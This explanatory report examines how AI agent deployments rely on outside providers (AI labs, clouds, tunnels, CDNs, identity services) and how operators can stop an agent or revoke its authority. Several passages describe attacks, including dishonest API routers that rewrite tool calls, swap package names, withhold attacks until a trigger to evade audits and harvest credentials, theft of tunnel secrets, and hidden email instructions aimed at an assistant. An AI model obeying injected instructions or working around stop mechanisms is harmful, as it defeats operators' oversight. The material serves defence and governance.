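# How AI agent deployments depend on infrastructure run by others

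## What does an AI agent depend on that its operator does not run?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little step-by-step human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process documents. An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and is responsible for it. Most operators own only part of what the agent needs. They rent the model from an AI laboratory and the computers from a cloud company, and buy sign-in, networking and messaging from other firms. Each of these firms is a provider, meaning a separate company whose service the deployment needs to work or the operator needs to control the deployment.

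Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step and returns the result, and the model plans again. A model on its own only produces output, so the surrounding software matters a great deal for control. In an example from Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a model asked to send an email emits a request, and nothing happens until a program with access to the email account acts on it. People can therefore halt an agent, whatever the model produces, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. However, much of the software they would have to reach runs on providers' machines.

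*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and apart from Chinese developers, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran their own models. The model is only one of the parts that others run. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) counts the cloud operator, the firm that supplies the agent and the firms that supply its tools as further parties, each controlling a different component.

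### An insurer's claims agent

A fictional insurer that uses an agent to settle small household claims can serve as an example. Allianz does similar work in Australia with Project Nemo, a system of seven agents that handles claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. One agent checks the customer's cover and another confirms the weather, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. Insurance News reported that a person makes the final decision on each payout. Processing time for claims under AUD 500 fell from about seven days to less than one, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Allianz is now developing more claims agents with the AI laboratory Anthropic.

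The fictional insurer has put its agent together from these parts:

- The model runs at an AI lab. The insurer reaches it over the lab's API, an interface through which one program calls another.
- The orchestration program, which runs the agent's loop, sits on a rented server in one cloud region (a group of data centres in one part of the world).
- The tools are a policy database and a payment system inside the insurer's own network. A tunnel leads to them: a connection opened from inside a private network to a provider's servers, through which outside requests can then come in.
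- Staff sign in through an identity provider, a service that checks who a person or program is and issues proof of it to other services.
- Staff watch and stop the agent in a web console. In front of the console stands a content delivery network (CDN), a provider's worldwide servers that receive a site's traffic first.
- Requests for approval arrive in a chat service.

Reid and colleagues use an insurer's internal claims pipeline as their example of the easiest case to govern, since one organisation controls every agent in it and can govern them all unilaterally. The insurer can set the rules on its own, but its ability to enforce them at a given moment depends on other companies' systems, which carry its orders to the agent.

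### One claim, from filing to payment

In Allianz's example, a customer loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut and files a claim online.

1. The orchestration program picks up the claim. The cloud company must keep the server running and keep outsiders away from the program's memory. Its permission system (often called IAM, for identity and access management) decides which identity may perform which action on which resource, and it must let this program open this file.
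2. The program sends the claim to the lab's API, together with a list of available tools. The model's reply is that it needs the customer's policy record. The lab must answer, and must answer with the model that the insurer chose.
3. The request for the record goes through the tunnel. One such product is Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, where MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. A small connector program inside the insurer's network has already dialled out to the network company Cloudflare and holds that connection open. The lab's servers send the request down the open connection. A second program, also inside the insurer's network, decrypts the request and forwards it to the policy server. The insurer's firewall needs no opening for traffic from outside.
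4. The policy server, which the insurer runs, checks the request's access token, a time-limited digital credential that lets its holder use a service. This check is the insurer's job. The tunnel carries traffic to the tools but does not authenticate to them, so Anthropic tells customers to make each tool server demand authorisation of its own. The identity provider must have issued the token to the right party.
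5. The model finds the claim valid and proposes a payment. The orchestration program posts the proposal in the chat service, where a claims handler approves it. The chat company must show the message to the right person and bring back the answer unchanged.
6. The payment order travels through the tunnel as the earlier request did, and the insurer's payment system pays.

Five outside companies had to do their part before the customer got AUD 250. Addresses in Anthropic's tunnel accept connections only from Claude, its model service, so the call to the payment system comes from Anthropic's side rather than from the insurer's orchestration program.

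### Stopping the same agent

That afternoon a supervisor notices that the agent has proposed several payments twice and that busy handlers have approved the duplicates. She decides to stop it.

Her browser first reaches the CDN, which must be up and must pass her request to the console unaltered. The console sends her to the identity provider, which must authenticate her and confirm her identity to the console. She then presses "stop". The console is the insurer's own software, but it can only request that the cloud company shut down the server that runs the orchestration program. The cloud's permission system must confirm that the console is allowed to make this request, and the cloud must then carry it out.

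The command now goes to a different part of the cloud from the one that has been doing the agent's work. Engineers divide a service into a control plane, which changes settings and starts or stops things, and a data plane, which carries the ongoing work. AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, a chapter of guidance from Amazon's cloud business, classes launching a virtual server as a control plane action and the running server as part of the data plane. Because control planes coordinate many systems at once, AWS considers them statistically more likely to fail than data planes.

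Even if the server shuts down, the lab may already have sent a payment order into the tunnel. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes an equivalent product in which a program inside the customer's network fetches requests from a queue, so an order could be waiting there when the supervisor presses the button. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the program's links to its tools, the server under the program, the servers under the model, the processors beneath them, and the electricity supply. A halt at any one of them is partial. If the program's server is shut down, tool calls already sent may still run, and somebody can restart the program elsewhere. Shutting off the model leaves the program in place. None of these halts recovers money that has already left the insurer's account.

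The supervisor therefore needs at least one more action. She can have the lab block the insurer's API key, or have the identity provider revoke the agent's access before it expires. The tunnel's connector program runs on the insurer's own machine, so a technician who can get to that machine can also shut the program down without help from any provider. That would cut the agent off from the policy and payment systems.

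The stop path consists of every system that must work for someone to issue a stop command to an agent and for that command to take effect. Here it includes the CDN, the identity provider, the console, the permission system and the cloud's control plane. The payment route also uses some of these systems, but not the CDN or the control plane's shutdown function. If either fails, the agent can keep settling claims while the supervisor gets an error page and cannot stop it.

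AWS builds its services so that running resources carry on when the control plane has trouble. Once launched, a virtual server doesn't need the control plane to stay up or even to restart after a reboot, according to AWS's *Static stability*. When the IAM control plane has trouble, changes to permissions may fail while existing identities still pass their checks, according to AWS's *Appendix A*. This behaviour is right for a web shop. AWS does not discuss agents in these documents, but it follows that an agent can keep both its server and its permissions during an outage, when nobody can take them away.

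How far this applies depends on how the insurer built its stop button. The orchestration program could check a database for a "stop" entry before every step. AWS's *Advanced Multi-AZ Resilience Patterns* classifies writing an item to a database table as data plane work in its chapter *Control planes and data planes*, so this button would avoid the cloud's control plane. It would work only as long as the program keeps checking, and the supervisor would still have to go through the CDN and the identity provider to press it.

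The insurer must also decide what happens when the program cannot complete a check. A system fails closed if it blocks activity in that situation, and fails open if it lets the activity continue. For example, if the chat service used for approvals goes down and the program holds every payment until a handler replies, the approval step fails closed and customers wait. If the insurer has set the program to pay small claims after an hour without a reply, the step fails open. Perez describes chemical plants in which a loss of power or signal commonly drives the process towards a safe state. A cloud server that loses contact with the console keeps running, so an operator who wants an agent to fail closed has to build that behaviour in.

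### What the insurer trusts each provider to do

In the two traces, the insurer places three kinds of trust in its providers. It trusts them to stay available. It trusts them not to alter or misuse what passes through their systems, and to keep out intruders who would. It also trusts them to pass on changes promptly, so that a permission the insurer withdraws at noon no longer works at one o'clock. The table applies each kind of trust to the insurer's deployment. Its entries follow from the providers' roles and do not record incidents.

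| Provider | The service is down | Someone misuses what passes through | A change takes effect late |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | The agent cannot choose its next step | An intruder reads claims or alters the model's requests | A cancelled API key still works |
| Cloud company | The agent halts, and perhaps the console too | An intruder reads or changes the program's memory | The agent keeps permissions that the insurer has withdrawn |
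| Tunnel provider | The agent cannot reach its tools | An observer sees when and how much the agent works | A closed tunnel still carries requests |
| Identity provider | Staff cannot sign in to stop the agent | An impostor obtains valid proof of being a supervisor | A dismissed supervisor can still sign in |
| CDN | Nobody can open the console | An intruder changes commands on their way to the console | Staff see an out-of-date page |
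| Chat service | Requests for approval do not arrive | An intruder forges an approval | A former claims handler can still approve payments |

A safeguard against one kind of failure may not protect against another. In Anthropic's tunnel, an inner layer of encryption keeps Cloudflare from reading requests and responses, though Cloudflare still learns the connecting machine's network address, the timing of connections and the volume of data. The insurer therefore has little need to trust Cloudflare with the content of claims, but it depends as much as before on Cloudflare staying online.

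Far more elaborate protection has the same limit. Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a system that uses special processor features to shield agents from the cloud operator. They assume the operator is hostile and may read unprotected memory or forge messages. But they leave denial of service out of scope, and the company that owns the machine can always turn it off.

Promptness is easy to overlook because a late change can look finished. A control plane has to make a change and spread it everywhere it must apply. When the console shows that the cloud has accepted an order, the supervisor knows that the change has been made, but not that it has spread everywhere.

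### Why these dependencies stay hidden

An operator may depend on some providers only because another company's product uses them. An insurer that uses Anthropic's tunnel also depends on Cloudflare, with which it may have no contract. Anthropic offers the tunnel as a research preview with no commitment on uptime or continuity, and notes that Cloudflare makes no availability commitment for the underlying transport either. Anthropic states this plainly in its documentation, but a manager who thinks of the purchase as "a model" has no particular reason to look for a network company. Buyers of business software are in a similar position. The agents in HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, choose their model automatically, and Staufer and colleagues found that they support only OpenAI models.

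Other dependencies are several suppliers removed from the operator. Staufer and colleagues describe a chain from model providers through orchestration platforms and agent builders to the final deployment, in which each firm sees only part of what the others contribute. A single supplier's service can also have dependencies that its customer doesn't know about. For example, an insurer in Sydney may run everything it knows of in an Australian cloud region. But AWS Organizations, which lets a customer set limits on all its accounts at once, has its control plane in us-east-1, a region in Virginia. If the insurer's emergency plan is to attach a policy that blocks all actions by the agent's account, that request has to go through us-east-1. Creating or deleting a storage container in any region also depends on us-east-1, according to AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1*.

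The hardest dependencies to notice matter only in an emergency. AWS gives the example of a break-glass account, an emergency administrator account for use when normal access fails. If staff create the account in advance but plan to attach its administrator rights only when they need them, they may not notice the problem until the IAM control plane fails and they cannot attach the rights. AWS advises customers to attach the rights beforehand and lock the credentials in a vault.

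An operator may also find out late that it cannot stop one agent alone. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four had none despite running autonomously. On some business platforms, the operator could only stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. Shared credentials can create a similar problem. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations give agents their own identity and 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. If the insurer's claims agent shares its key with other programs, revoking the key cuts off all of them, and the supervisor may discover which ones only afterwards.

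## What is being trusted when an agent is reached through a tunnel or a content delivery network?

In the fictional insurer's deployment, the tunnel carries the agent's calls to the policy database and the payment system, and the CDN carries the supervisor's commands to the console. One company, such as Cloudflare, could supply both, but it would see very different things in each role.

The difference comes from where the encryption ends. Most internet traffic is encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses. The machine receiving a connection presents a certificate and proves with the matching private key that it is the rightful holder of its address. The two ends then agree on keys, and only they can read the messages or change them unnoticed. TLS "terminates" at the machine that decrypts the traffic, and machines in between pass on data they cannot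 read.

### How a request travels through Anthropic's tunnel

A company firewall usually blocks connections from outside and permits those that start inside. Anthropic's *Architecture and components* explains that "outbound-only" describes the connection and not the requests, which travel inwards over it. The two programs that the insurer runs inside its network are cloudflared, Cloudflare's open-source connector, and a proxy written by Anthropic. A request for a customer's policy record then takes these steps, going by Anthropic's description:

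1. The connector dials out to Cloudflare's servers on port 7844, identifies itself with a secret called the tunnel token, and holds the connection open.
2. Claude needs the record. Anthropic's servers send the request to an address such as policy.abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com, in which Anthropic assigned "abc123" and the insurer chose "policy".
3. Cloudflare passes the request down the open connection to the connector, which hands it to the proxy.
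4. The proxy decrypts the request, looks up where "policy" leads, checks that the destination is an allowed private address, and forwards the request to the policy server.
5. The policy server answers, and the response returns by the same route.

The address check in step 4 keeps anyone from using the proxy to reach machines the insurer never meant to connect. By default, it allows the standard private address ranges, which cover most of a typical company network. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* therefore advises customers to limit the allowed addresses to those of the tool servers.

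Three layers protect each request. The outer layer combines a check on network addresses with mutual TLS between Anthropic and Cloudflare, in which both sides prove their identity. This layer keeps outsiders from sending requests into the tunnel.

The outer encryption ends at Cloudflare. A second, inner TLS session runs between Anthropic's servers and the insurer's proxy, and it keeps Cloudflare and the connector from reading or altering the content. The insurer sets up its own certificate authority to issue the proxy's certificate, and only the insurer holds the private keys. Anthropic does not connect until the insurer has registered that authority's certificate, so nobody can leave out the inner session by mistake.

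In the remaining layer, the tool server itself checks the access token, under a standard called OAuth. This guards against misuse by traffic that has come through the tunnel legitimately, such as an agent with a valid connection that requests records it isn't authorized to see. If an insurer skips this check, the tunnel still encrypts the traffic, but the database is open to anything that comes through it.

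The layers hide nothing from Anthropic, because the inner session begins there. The insurer also relies on Anthropic to ensure that Claude sends requests only to tunnels belonging to the same organisation. Cloudflare learns the timing and volume of traffic, the tunnel's subdomain and a fingerprint of the connector's host. Its contract with Anthropic restricts how it may use this data.

### What a thief would need

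Anthropic warns that an attacker who steals both the tunnel token and one of the TLS private keys could impersonate the proxy and read the requests, including the OAuth tokens inside them. The token lets the attacker attach a connector to the tunnel, and the key lets them complete the inner TLS handshake. The attacker could presumably answer requests too, although Anthropic mentions only reading them. For example, they could send the claims agent a policy record showing cover that the customer never bought.

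An intruder needs both the token and the key. Anthropic's instructions for removing a tunnel show that the automated setup stores them together, in one folder or one Kubernetes secret, so an intruder who can read the token can probably read the key as well.

An attacker may also be able to get in without touching the insurer's network. According to Anthropic's *Manage tunnels in the Claude Console*, the web console shows administrators the tunnel token and lets them register new certificates. Someone who took over an administrator's account could therefore copy the token and register their own certificate authority. Anthropic does not describe this attack, but it recommends single sign-on for administrators who manage tunnels. With single sign-on, the insurer's identity provider protects the tunnel as well as the stop console.

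Anthropic tells customers who suspect a theft to stop the two programs, detach the tool servers and archive the tunnel. The insurer can stop the programs without any provider's help, but a thief with copies of the secrets could still run a connector elsewhere until archiving invalidates the token. The insurer has to archive the tunnel through Anthropic's console or API.

Anthropic launched the product in May 2026, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces MCP Tunnels for Private Agent Access to Internal Systems* (2026) reported. In late November it was still a research preview, open to customers on request and with no promise of availability. The insurer can run copies of the two programs on several hosts, which protects it if one of its own machines fails but not if Cloudflare has an outage. It must also renew the proxy's certificate, which the setup program issues for 90 days. If it forgets, the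 inner handshake should fail and the agent would lose its tools even though every provider was working.

### Why an ordinary CDN sees more

A CDN normally terminates TLS on its own servers. When the supervisor opens the console, her browser connects to the CDN, which presents a certificate for the console's address, decrypts her request and opens a separate connection to the console. The CDN has to decrypt traffic to keep copies of pages and filter out attacks.

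Her sign-in session and her "stop" command therefore pass through the CDN in readable form. Someone who controlled the CDN could drop the command and send back a page showing the agent as stopped, or use her session to issue other commands. This follows from the CDN's position and is not a report of anything a CDN has done.

A tunnel provider may be able to read the traffic it carries, just as a CDN can. Anthropic's inner TLS session encrypts traffic that would otherwise be plaintext on Cloudflare's servers. An operator who sets up a tunnel without an inner layer of encryption may be trusting the tunnel provider as much as they would a CDN.

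### Services that sit between the agent and the model

Some agents reach their model through another company's API router, which gives developers one address and one bill for the models of many AI labs. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenRouter and LiteLLM as examples, and Zapier and Pipedream as similar services for tools. Like a CDN, a router terminates TLS and opens a second connection to the lab. But it also carries the model's instructions to the agent, and the agent cannot tell whether they arrived unchanged or whether the requested model produced them.

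Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, set out four things a dishonest router can do:

- It can rewrite a tool call, such as a command that the agent is about to run.
- It can replace the name of a software package in an install command with a near-identical name that leads to malicious code.
- It can hold back its attack until it sees a certain keyword or a certain number of requests, so that an auditor's tests find nothing.
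- It can search the traffic for passwords and keys.

If the insurer used such a router, the router could change the account number in a proposed payment before the claims handler saw it, and the handler would unknowingly approve the wrong payee. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) says that lists of permitted commands and automated reviews of the model's output have a similar weakness, because both assume that the response came from the lab. The paper cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers, of which nine (about 2 per cent) inserted malicious tool calls and 18 (about 4 per cent) misused credentials passing through them. These figures show that the attacks happen, but not how often they happen at large, established services.

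Li and colleagues propose a design, TrustedARI, in which the router handles requests without seeing their content. The agent and the router act together as a single TLS client, and the agent verifies the lab's identity itself. Each holds a share of the request key, so they must build the request together. The agent contributes the prompt, the router contributes its API key, and neither sees the other's part. Once the router releases its share of the response key, only the agent can read the response. The router still has to charge for usage it cannot see, so the agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it has reported the usage figure correctly, without revealing the rest of the response. The labs do not have to change anything.

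The team tested a prototype on one server with four simulated networks. Setting up a connection to a provider took 1.0 to 7.4 seconds, after 5.7 to 28.2 seconds of preparation that the agent and router can do in advance. Setup used 134 MB of data, 39 per cent less than DiStefano, an earlier protocol, and is needed only once per provider address. Proving the bill took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 98.7 seconds for a combination of older methods, and can be done after the work is finished.

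The paper's summary understates the overhead of each request, because the 0.19 seconds and 0.58 MB that Li and colleagues report cover only the extra work of hiding how the request is structured. On ten real services, including GitHub and OpenAI, building a complete encrypted request took an average of 1.32 seconds of computation and 42.65 MB of communication, although the requests themselves averaged 543 bytes. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 calls would exchange about 2 GB with its router.

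The security proof also assumes that the router follows the protocol, even if its operator is curious or greedy. A router that inserts malicious tool calls may not follow it, and Li and colleagues leave that case to an extension of the design. Xie and colleagues assume that the operator is hostile. Their system, AEGIS, lets only 851 lines of code handle the traffic in readable form. That code runs in a hardware enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot look into, and the agent's side checks the code before sending anything. In their tests, AEGIS blocked all four attacks and added about six milliseconds per request. Its users still have to trust the enclave's hardware and whoever audited the code, and the router's operator can still make requests fail. An operator that uses only one lab can remove the problem by calling the lab directly, without giving anything up.

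### Agents that their owners left open to the internet

OpenClaw deployments without tunnels illustrate why tunnels are useful. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant, created by Peter Steinberger, that runs on its owner's machine and can act in the owner's email, chat and other accounts. The owner controls it through a web panel served by a component called the gateway, which by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Many owners wanted to use the assistant from anywhere, so they put it on a rented cloud server and opened the panel to the internet.

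Security companies have tried to count these installations. On 28 January 2026, Modat checked 1,487 machines that announced on the network that they were running the software. Three days later, Censys searched for the title of the panel's web page, as described in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes how Bitsight probed the default port across the whole internet every day for 13 days and added up the distinct installations. SecurityScorecard published a first figure, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and a much higher one in February.

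Two late counts used Censys data. According to Claw Times, one was a number that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up during a conference interview. The other, in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), came from a security blog's own query.

| Source of the figure | Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
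| Modat | 28 January | 88 | Reachable panels among 1,487 self-announcing machines |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with the panel's title |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct installations over the period, default port only |
| SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | Early 2026 | 40,214 | Installations, on 28,663 network addresses |
| SecurityScorecard, in CyberDesserts | February | 135,000 | Installations recognised by their responses |
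| Maor, in Claw Times | Late March | Almost 500,000 | Live Censys search |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Installations that Censys had identified and recently scanned |

Some of the spread reflects real growth, since Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Differences in counting method explain much of the rest. A running total is higher than a count for a single day, and one network address can host several installations. But Maor and CyberDesserts used the same company's data at about the same time, and their figures still differ by a factor of eight, probably because they searched for different things. CyberDesserts's figure of about 63,000 is the better supported for the end of March, because it published its query and others can repeat it. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, uses the half-million figure. CyberDesserts also infers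 that exposure had fallen by 53 per cent since February, but it compares counts from two companies' scanners, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Most of the exposed panels that Censys found still required a token, but Cruz points out that OpenClaw accepted a single-letter password. MITRE (2026) describes a case from January in which a researcher found hundreds of exposed panels, read the credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file, and gained full control of the agent's container by typing requests into its chat window.

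### The recommended remedy and its own flaws

OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* ranks the ways to reach the panel from elsewhere. The top two both keep the gateway closed to everything except its own machine. One is an SSH tunnel, in which the owner's laptop makes an encrypted login to that machine and reaches the panel through it, without needing an outside provider. The other is Tailscale Serve, a feature of a commercial private network that only the owner's devices can join. Direct exposure to the internet comes last, as a rare and high-risk choice. Many owners reportedly use Cloudflare's tunnels instead, but Censys found no reliable figures on how many.

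A tunnel can expose software that trusts every request from its own machine. The tunnel's connector often runs on the same machine as the agent and passes outside requests on from there, so they look local to the gateway. An optional OpenClaw plugin for the messaging program BlueBubbles accepted any request from the local machine without a password. Outsiders could send the agent forged messages when it ran behind Tailscale, Cloudflare Tunnel or ngrok, another tunnel service, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026). The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.12.

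A second flaw concerned proof of identity. Tailscale can attach a header to each request, a line of data that names the user. OpenClaw can accept this header in place of a password, but its developers meant that only for the panel's live connection. Up to version 2026.2.19-2, the gateway also accepted the header on its ordinary web routes, according to OSV's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026), so someone on the trusted network could use those routes without the token or password that the owner had set. OSV rates the severity as medium (6.9 out of 10) and notes that the recommended setup was not affected. Version 2026.2.21 limits the header to the panel's connection again.

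The problem came back in another form for owners who ran cloudflared on the agent's machine. They had to list that machine as a trusted source of identity headers, which let any other program running there forge them. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832*, OpenClaw has rejected such headers since version 2026.5.18 unless the owner explicitly allows them.

### What a tunnel removes and what it adds

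A tunnel such as Anthropic's takes the entrance to the operator's systems off the public internet. People who scan for open ports do not find it, so they cannot guess passwords or exploit a newly published flaw before the owner installs the fix. This is a large gain for OpenClaw because every owner has to install updates separately, and researchers filed 470 security advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026).

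In return, the operator depends on a provider staying online, has secrets to guard, and runs other companies' software inside its own network. In Anthropic's design, the proxy that reads every request is a program the insurer did not write. Anthropic advises customers to pin their chosen version by its cryptographic fingerprint, so that an altered copy cannot replace it unnoticed.

A tunnel does not stop harmful content that arrives by a legitimate route. Cruz gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to the assistant that reads it. The email arrives through the owner's mailbox, so shielding the panel does not stop it.

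The effect of an outage depends on what the tunnel carries. The insurer's agent makes its tool calls through the tunnel, so if the tunnel fails, the agent can no longer look up policies or pay claims. An OpenClaw owner sends commands through the tunnel, while the agent reaches its model and the owner's accounts over separate connections. If that tunnel fails, the agent can keep sending emails, but its owner cannot open the panel and would have to stop it through a connected chat app or by logging in to the machine another way.

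## How do identity providers and cloud permission systems give an agent authority and take it back?

The claims agent's request reaches the policy server through a tunnel, and the server checks an access token before it answers. The insurer could instead give the agent an API key, a fixed secret that works for anyone who has a copy, but fixed secrets are hard to manage when programs use them. Microsoft points out that a program can't complete a second sign-in check as a person can, must store its secrets somewhere, and often has no formal process for ending its access.

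Workload identity federation lets a running program, or workload, sign in to one company's systems without a fixed secret, because those systems accept another company's statement about which program is calling. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for how agents should sign in to services, lists federation as the method for reaching clouds because it replaces permanent keys with short-lived credentials.

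### From a running program to an access token

Suppose the insurer keeps customers' photographs in storage at AWS and runs the orchestration program in another company's cloud. The program gets to a photograph in four steps:

1. The program proves what it is. An identity system such as SPIRE, an open-source tool, inspects properties of the process that is asking, such as the host and the cloud account it runs under.
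2. The identity provider writes a short statement that names the program, the intended recipient and an expiry time, and signs it with a private key.
3. The program sends the statement to AWS and asks for a role, a named set of permissions that a caller can take on for a limited time. AWS checks the signature with the provider's public key, compares the statement with the role's trust policy, and returns temporary credentials.
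4. The program sends these credentials with its request. AWS checks that they are genuine and in date, and that the role's permissions cover this action on this file.

The trust policy in step 3 is needed because one provider may sign statements for many customers. GitHub, for example, issues them to automated software jobs across its platform, so a valid signature shows only that some GitHub job is calling. The policy must also check whose job it is. Since May 2026, it can use either of two fields in GitHub's statement to do this, according to AWS's *Document history for IAM*.

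The credentials for a role last one hour by default, and AWS lets customers extend this to 12 hours. The program repeats the exchange when the credentials expire.

None of these checks covers what the program will do with its access. Otsuka and colleagues write that a workload credential authenticates the container, not the content. A model that follows instructions hidden in a claim form therefore still sends its requests with valid credentials.

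### Acting for a person

When a claims handler asks the agent to look up a policy, the agent's request to the policy server must identify both the handler and the agent. If the agent used the handler's token, the server's log would show only the handler.

Token exchange, an internet standard (RFC 8693), solves this. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a version for companies that send all tool calls through one gateway. The agent first obtains a token for the handler, then exchanges it at the identity provider for a second token addressed to the gateway. The second token identifies the handler as the subject and the agent as the actor, under one signature. The gateway can then limit the agent to what that handler may see.

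The first token is addressed to the agent and the second to the gateway. The paper reports that confusing the two is the most common configuration mistake. The identity provider must check that the first token was addressed to the agent. If an engineer sets it to look for the gateway's name instead, it will reject genuine tokens.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent may also hand part of its work to other agents. The insurer's orchestrator could give the policy check to one sub-agent and the weather check to another, as Allianz does. Each time a sub-agent exchanges a token, the new token lists one more actor, so the last service in the chain can see every actor that passed the request along.

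This list does not reduce anyone's permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that permissions ought to narrow at each handover, but that the standard does not require the infrastructure to calculate and enforce a smaller set. An ordinary token also cannot rule out a harmful combination of permissions. An agent allowed to read documents and send email can send a confidential document to an outsider, because each step is permitted. *Agent Authenticator* would limit a sub-agent to a subset of its parent's permitted services and actions, with an expiry date no later than its parent's. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles a single handover well, but no deployed standard covers how to verify longer chains.

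Limits on totals need a further mechanism because sub-agents acting at the same time can jointly exceed them. Suppose the insurer allows AUD 1,000 of automatic payments a day, and two sub-agents each see AUD 250 remaining. If both pay a claim of that size, the total exceeds the limit by AUD 250. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the system check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, so that only one sub-agent can take the last AUD 250.

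Token exchange also needs a working identity provider at every handover, as *HDP* (2026) notes. Some designs avoid this by letting an agent derive a weaker token from its own without contacting anyone, so sub-agents can start work even when the provider is down. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that if a user withdraws the first agent's access, these designs offer no clear way to pass the withdrawal down the chain.

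### Why everything rests on the signing key

In the photograph example, AWS's only information about the orchestration program is the identity provider's statement, which it accepts because the signature matches the provider's public key. Anyone who held the private key could sign a statement naming any program or member of staff, and AWS could not distinguish it from a real one. The private key is the root of trust, meaning that every later check depends on it staying secret.

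The access a forged statement could give depends on the system's design. With AWS, it would give access to every role whose trust policy accepts that provider's statements about that identity. If the token itself lists the holder's permissions, as in Microsoft's Entra ID, a forger could forge those too. Disabling the agent's account would not stop a forged token from working at a service that checks only the signature. The provider would have to replace the signing key and get every service to reject the old one, which would also invalidate the genuine tokens signed with it.

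An operator can restrict which agents each certificate authority may vouch for. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that every organisation run its own certificate authority for its agents, and that others accept its certificates only for that organisation's agents. They tested this rule in a simulation with five models. In one attack, an authority issued a certificate for another organisation's agent. The attack failed every time with the rule in place, compared with 75 per cent of the time without any defence, when the models often refused the request.

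The rule protects organisations from each other's authorities, but each authority can still vouch for anything within its own organisation. The simulation also ran inside a single process, so it did not test sending keys and certificates over a real network. The insurer should therefore accept each provider only for the roles that need it. For example, it could accept GitHub's statements for the role that installs new software but refuse them for the role that reads claims.

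### Why a revoked token can keep working

An operator has more reasons to withdraw authority from an agent than from an employee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the end of a task, the removal of a tool, a change of model or prompt, a leaked credential, and signs that someone has tampered with the agent's memory or instructions. It recommends a "suspended" state separate from "retired", so an operator can cut off an agent at once and still keep its records.

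How soon a withdrawal of authority takes effect depends on how services check the agent's token. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the German security company ERNW, distinguishes two designs for this check.

A self-contained token is a signed text that holds the user's name, permissions and expiry time. The service checks the signature with the issuer's public key and reads these details from the token. It never contacts the issuer, so it cannot detect that an administrator has since disabled the account.

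A reference token is a random string that doesn't contain its permissions, so the service has to query the issuer for them, a step called introspection. If the service does this for every request, the first request after the issuer records a revocation fails, but every request then depends on the issuer. The service can query less often by caching the responses, but it may then accept a revoked token until its next query.

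If the identity provider goes down, a claims agent using self-contained tokens can keep working until its current token expires. With reference tokens, the policy server cannot complete its check, so the agent's access depends on whether the insurer built the server to deny or allow requests it can't check.

Entra ID uses self-contained tokens. According to Microsoft, an application usually receives an access token that lasts 60 to 90 minutes and a refresh token, valid for 14 days or more, that it uses to get the next access token. Entra can check the account again at each renewal. Renewals stop when an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens, but ERNW points out that the current access token still works for up to 90 minutes.

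Standards bodies have defined ways to close this gap, including introspection and a revocation request, but Entra supports neither. Microsoft considers introspection too resource-intensive at its scale. ERNW adds that the revocation request would not help with self-contained tokens, because it notifies only the issuer, and services would still not check with it. An internet draft for a published list of revoked tokens expired without becoming a standard.

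Shorter token lifetimes make a revocation take effect sooner, so an agent with five-minute tokens loses its access within five minutes. But Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk. They also make the agent more dependent on its identity provider, because an outage that prevents it from renewing a five-minute token cuts off its access within five minutes.

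### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's own solution is continuous access evaluation (CAE). Entra notifies participating services of important account events, such as an administrator disabling the account, resetting its password or revoking its refresh tokens. The service then rejects the account's tokens even if they have not expired. Entra sends these notifications as events happen, so the service doesn't have to check with Entra on every request.

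Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delay at four Microsoft services, three times for each type of event. SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected tokens within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, the general interface to Microsoft's cloud data, took from a few seconds to several minutes. Three measurements per event type are too few for precise estimates, but all these delays are far shorter than 90 minutes.

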